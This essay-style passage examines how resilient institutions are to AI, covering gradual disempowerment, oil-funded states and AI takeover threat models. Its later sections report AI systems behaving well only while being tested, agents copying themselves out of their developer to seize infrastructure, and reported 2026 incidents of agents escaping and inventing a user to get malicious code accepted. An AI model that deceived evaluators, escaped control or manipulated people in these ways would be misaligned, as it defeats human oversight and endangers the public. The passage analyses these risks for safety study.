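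Simons and colleagues adapted the framework in 2026 to assess how companies that deploy AI agents affect everyone else's resilience. In their version, a company increases society's vulnerability when hospitals or power companies come to depend on its agents. It adds coping capacity if it gives customers tools to detect a failing agent and provides staff to help them recover. It adds adaptive capacity by searching for failures before release and publishing what it learns, so that others can avoid the same failures.

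They tried the method on Microsoft's public documents. Using public documents makes the assessment easy to repeat, but they show what a company promises more reliably than what it does. A review of published policies might well have missed the weakness in Binance's AI tool.

To validate such indicators, researchers would have to record the scores first and then see whether they predict losses. They could do this with the attacks of autumn 2026 by comparing August data on how quickly organisations installed updates and how much spare capacity their response teams had with losses from October to December. They would need to adjust for how often each organisation was attacked and for differences in reporting, since a country that requires companies to disclose breaches, as Japan does, will look worse than one that does not.

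Comparing organisations would work better than comparing countries. Suppose 10% of high-scoring hospitals and 20% of low-scoring ones suffer a serious breach. With 100 hospitals in each group, the margin of error on that ten-point difference is almost ten points, so the test could barely detect it. With 1,000 in each group, the margin is about three points. There are fewer than 200 countries, and they differ in far more ways than hospitals do.

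A score that passed this test might still be useless in an AI-assisted epidemic, just as measures designed after one banking crisis failed in another. Researchers would have to test it on several kinds of shock before calling it a measure of general resilience. They would also need to know whether raising the score reduces harm. A government could find out by offering free security improvements to a random half of the hospitals that apply and comparing the number of breaches in the two halves.

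Realistic exercises could provide evidence sooner. AISI could repeat the Zero Energy test with a security team on duty, and then with three attacks at once. Like a bank's stress test, this would be informative only about the attacks its designers thought to include. The results would also need to be dated, because they can quickly go out of date. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had broken into even the easier network, but in November the best one broke into Zero Energy in 15 hours.

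## Institutions that have always depended on human participation

Every institution in the earlier sections depended on people to keep it going. Soldiers defended states, taxpayers helped rescue banks, and in 2020 millions of people slowed an epidemic by staying at home. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people fairly well largely because they needed human participation. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, institutions might keep running but stop serving people, and their past recoveries would be poor evidence that people could correct this.

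In this argument, companies, governments and individuals each adopt AI because it helps them, and people as a whole end up with little influence over their future. The argument doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a system that seeks power. People now exert some of their influence deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But governments also depend on their taxpayers and soldiers, so a government that ruins them weakens itself even if nobody protests. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

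### The economy, culture and the state

Employers pay workers because they need them, and workers' spending largely determines what the economy produces. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so workers could move to others. AI may eventually do nearly all mental work, including any new kinds that emerge. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would then lose business to faster competitors. Firms also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they employ people, but mostly not when they use AI.

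In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on benefits or investments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher version, businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy, and some necessities become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is roughly right, several years of good employment figures would be weak evidence that wages will hold up as automation continues.

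Ideas and customs have also needed people to spread them. An ideology could do enormous harm, but one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on most of what people read could keep such an ideology going without human followers. An early case is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now easily start behaving the same way. This caused little harm. The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative, since people are still the main audience.

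Governments have relied on people for taxes, administration and force. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated weapons and surveillance would need the cooperation of far fewer people. It might also detect and stop protests before they could put any pressure on it.

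These systems may not correct one another. If the state made up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. A country that restricts AI to avoid these problems may fall behind countries that don't.

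### What past recoveries cannot show

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies recovered from past shocks with the help of the public, whose work, taxes and obedience nobody could replace. Those recoveries don't show what would happen without that help, just as a bank that the same backer has rescued five times hasn't shown that it could survive alone.

Suppose one historian thinks democracies recovered from crises because people could strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders. Another thinks they recovered because of laws and habits that would survive even if people lost that power. Both would have expected the recoveries equally, so neither those recoveries nor another century of similar ones would be evidence for one theory over the other.

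The argument therefore weakens the case for optimism, but it does not show that institutions will fail people they no longer need. Pensioners are a possible counterexample, since most do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend large sums on them. One could reply that pensioners vote in countries that still depend on workers, and that those workers expect to grow old themselves. A better test would be a state that can fund itself without taxing its people.

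### States funded by oil

Political scientists call a state that relies largely on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, a rentier state. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 (least democratic) to 10. He compared these scores with each country's fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, adjusting for income, religion, previous score and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country whose fuel exports were worth 30% of GDP scored about one point lower than a similar country with none.

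Ross tested three explanations and found some support for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. These governments can also spend more on soldiers and police. Growth based on oil may also fail to produce the educated, specialised workforce that tends to press for democracy. Ross also cited a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

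The countries with the most oil may have been less democratic for other, older reasons. When Ross used a method that compares each country only with itself over time, the link with oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011) focused on this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data they collected going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil and minerals kept countries authoritarian, and judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on such resources had benefited or been unaffected.

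Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before the late 1970s. Foreign companies had kept most oil profits until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s gave those profits to governments. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. This result held when they compared each country with itself. They also objected that looking only at countries with oil cannot show whether oil slowed democratisation.

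One of the two was defending his own earlier finding, and other studies have had mixed results. But the explanation fits the history of the oil industry, and it shows how a long record can be more misleading than a short one. Haber and Menaldo's data covered about 175 years in which governments seldom controlled the oil money and only about 30 in which they did. Two centuries of data on how governments treat people they need could similarly mislead us about how governments would treat people they no longer need.

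Oil states are only a partial guide to AI, however. The evidence is mainly about dictatorships that fail to become democratic, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that existing democracies will weaken from within. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, even though its fuel exports were worth 13% of GDP in 1995. This suggests that countries with strong democratic institutions may keep them if they establish control over AI revenue early. But Norway's government still taxes its people and relies on them for almost everything else.

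Iran's government had ample oil money in the 1970s and spent much of it on the military. In late 1978 the country's oil workers went on strike, which cut off much of that money. The army declared itself neutral the following February, and the regime fell. Oil workers were a small part of the workforce, but they had power because they were hard to replace. A government whose oil wells and weapons ran without people would not have had this weakness. Workers' share of income is therefore an imperfect measure of their power, because that power may depend on a few jobs that nobody has yet automated.

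### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios like this include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would resist. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–1812, to the Hollywood writers who struck over AI and other issues in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Countries also differ in how they regulate AI and protect workers, so a decline in human influence need not be worldwide.

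The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider regulation and redistribution and explain why these might fail. But they say little about how people would organise, and they mention revolt mostly to suggest that automated security forces could prevent it. Jedlička is right that this leaves out much of what usually happens when millions of people lose status or income.

The success of resistance may still depend on the kind of power that AI would remove. The Hollywood strike lasted 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI, partly because studios needed the writers. The Luddites had much less success. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Those soldiers could at least have refused their orders. People do not need jobs to vote, but a vote changes little unless officials and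 police carry out the result.

Timing is therefore crucial. In the model where wages rise before they collapse, workers have the most power when they have the least reason to protest. By the time they have good reason, employers may no longer need them. Jedlička's possible answer is that people can respond to what they expect. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A campaign that won lasting legal protections while employers still needed people would not have to rely on strikes later.

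Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene. They suggest taxing income from AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building faster democratic processes. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more firms will try to evade it. Jedlička concedes that suppressed revolts can entrench the existing order, and warns that survivorship bias can lead people to assume societies will always correct themselves.

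Data could narrow this disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how well people can still influence policy through democratic means. If people's political influence held steady in places where AI had replaced much of the workforce, that would be strong evidence against their view. No such place exists yet. If AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did, people may have decades to act.

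### Christiano's warning

People could also lose control much faster if AI systems deliberately acted against them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Paul Christiano warned a Toronto audience in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, once ran safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth and even the American president could not stop them.

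Christiano put the chance at roughly 50% over three years if development continues as fast as possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These are one expert's judgements, and the sceptical forecasters discussed earlier thought AI catastrophe far less likely, even over the whole century. Häggström (2026) summarises one of his scenarios in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. In it, a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

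### How an intelligent opponent differs from a crash or a virus

An intelligent opponent can read a government's emergency plan and work around it, which a virus cannot do even though it evolves. If a ministry has prepared for 99 of the 100 things that could go wrong, and accidents happen at random, it has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 accidents without meeting the one it missed. An opponent that had studied the ministry would start with that one. Even a genuine clean record would therefore be almost no evidence of how the ministry would fare against such an attack.

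An intelligent opponent can also exploit disagreements among the people trying to stop it. In Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), Christiano describes how an AI system might recruit human allies and turn groups with conflicting aims against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame AI, the companies or the government itself. Officials may have to deal with rumours during an epidemic, but a virus cannot invent rumours to protect itself.

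AI agents are harder to defeat if they can copy themselves. Police can end a small conspiracy by arresting its members, but if AI agents have copied themselves to thousands of computers, shutting down most of the copies may not be enough. The remaining copies could learn from the failed attempt and try something else.

A system may also behave well because it knows people are testing it. Christiano says this already happens. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, and a safe one passes every test. A deceptive system that misbehaves in 10% of tests would almost certainly fail at least one of 100. If it recognises most tests and misbehaves in only 1%, it has a 37% chance of passing them all, and a system with a perfect record still has a 27% chance of being deceptive. Banks can also hide losses from a regulator, but the timing of a financial crash doesn't depend on whether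 inspectors are present.

Small incidents of this general kind have already happened. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's account of a British government test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and invented a user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. Neither incident led to a lasting loss of control. As with other near misses, how people regained control is more informative than the fact that they did. OpenAI did not disclose its incident until the end of July.

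### Why there might be no second attempt

Much of the resilience described in earlier sections came after a failure. Countries along the Danube built better defences after the flood of 2002, and places that had suffered from SARS acted sooner against COVID-19. People can learn from failure in this way only if they are still free to act on the lesson. A flood recedes regardless of what people plan to build afterwards, but after an AI takeover, the systems in charge would have reason to prevent people from regaining control.

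Recovery has also often depended on outsiders. The democracies that Germany invaded in 1940, such as Norway and Belgium, could not free themselves, and democracy returned because the Allies won the war. If AI systems took control everywhere, no outside allies would be left to help. Gradual disempowerment could make this kind of takeover easier, since a country whose power stations and payments already ran without people would have fewer ways to resist.

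Still, a disaster that AI causes need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence, and point out that evidence for one step towards these outcomes is not evidence for the other steps. An AI system might break into thousands of computers and still lose control of them if people cut the power. Anyone arguing that recovery is impossible has to explain why intervention, adaptation and rebuilding would all fail.

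### Institutions that have faced intelligent opponents

Institutions have long experience of people who plan, lie and study their routines. Companies have auditors because some employees steal, and many constitutions divide power because their drafters expected ambitious politicians to abuse it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the Toronto lectures that there are few examples in nature of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. But ministers direct scientists who are cleverer than they are. They can do so partly because other scientists can check the work and courts can punish fraud.

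The case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, supports both sides of the argument. He sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests, and at least ten of the agency's sources were executed. The agency survived, and the FBI arrested him in 1994. But Ames was one man, and his colleagues were not working with him. If most of the agency's staff had been copies of Ames, the investigation might never have begun.

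A record against weaker opponents also doesn't show how an institution would fare against a much stronger one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, where AI went within about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A professional's perfect record against computers was useless as a forecast. Governing a country is much less orderly than playing a board game, and an AI system would need electricity, computers and people's cooperation as well as good plans. But it could still improve faster than an institution can revise its defences.

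Defenders can also use AI to watch other AI systems, look for flaws in software and check important decisions. They start with legal authority and control of most of the computers. These advantages could preserve the present balance, as long as the defending systems are reliable. If companies train these systems much like the ones they watch, both might fail in the same situations or even cooperate. Christiano hopes AI will help solve the problem of control, but thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

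People who expect a takeover need to show that AI systems would pursue goals contrary to people's wishes, that they could gain enough power before anyone stopped them, and that people could not win it back. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that AI agents will sometimes work against people who get in their way, but much weaker evidence about whether they could hold power. People who trust institutions need evidence about how those institutions would fare against opponents more capable than any they have faced. Governments could gather some of this evidence by telling an advanced AI system to escape from an isolated copy of a real network, and giving the defenders only weaker AI to help them. They could then measure how long the system went unnoticed, and whether the defenders could regain control after it had taken over half of their computers.
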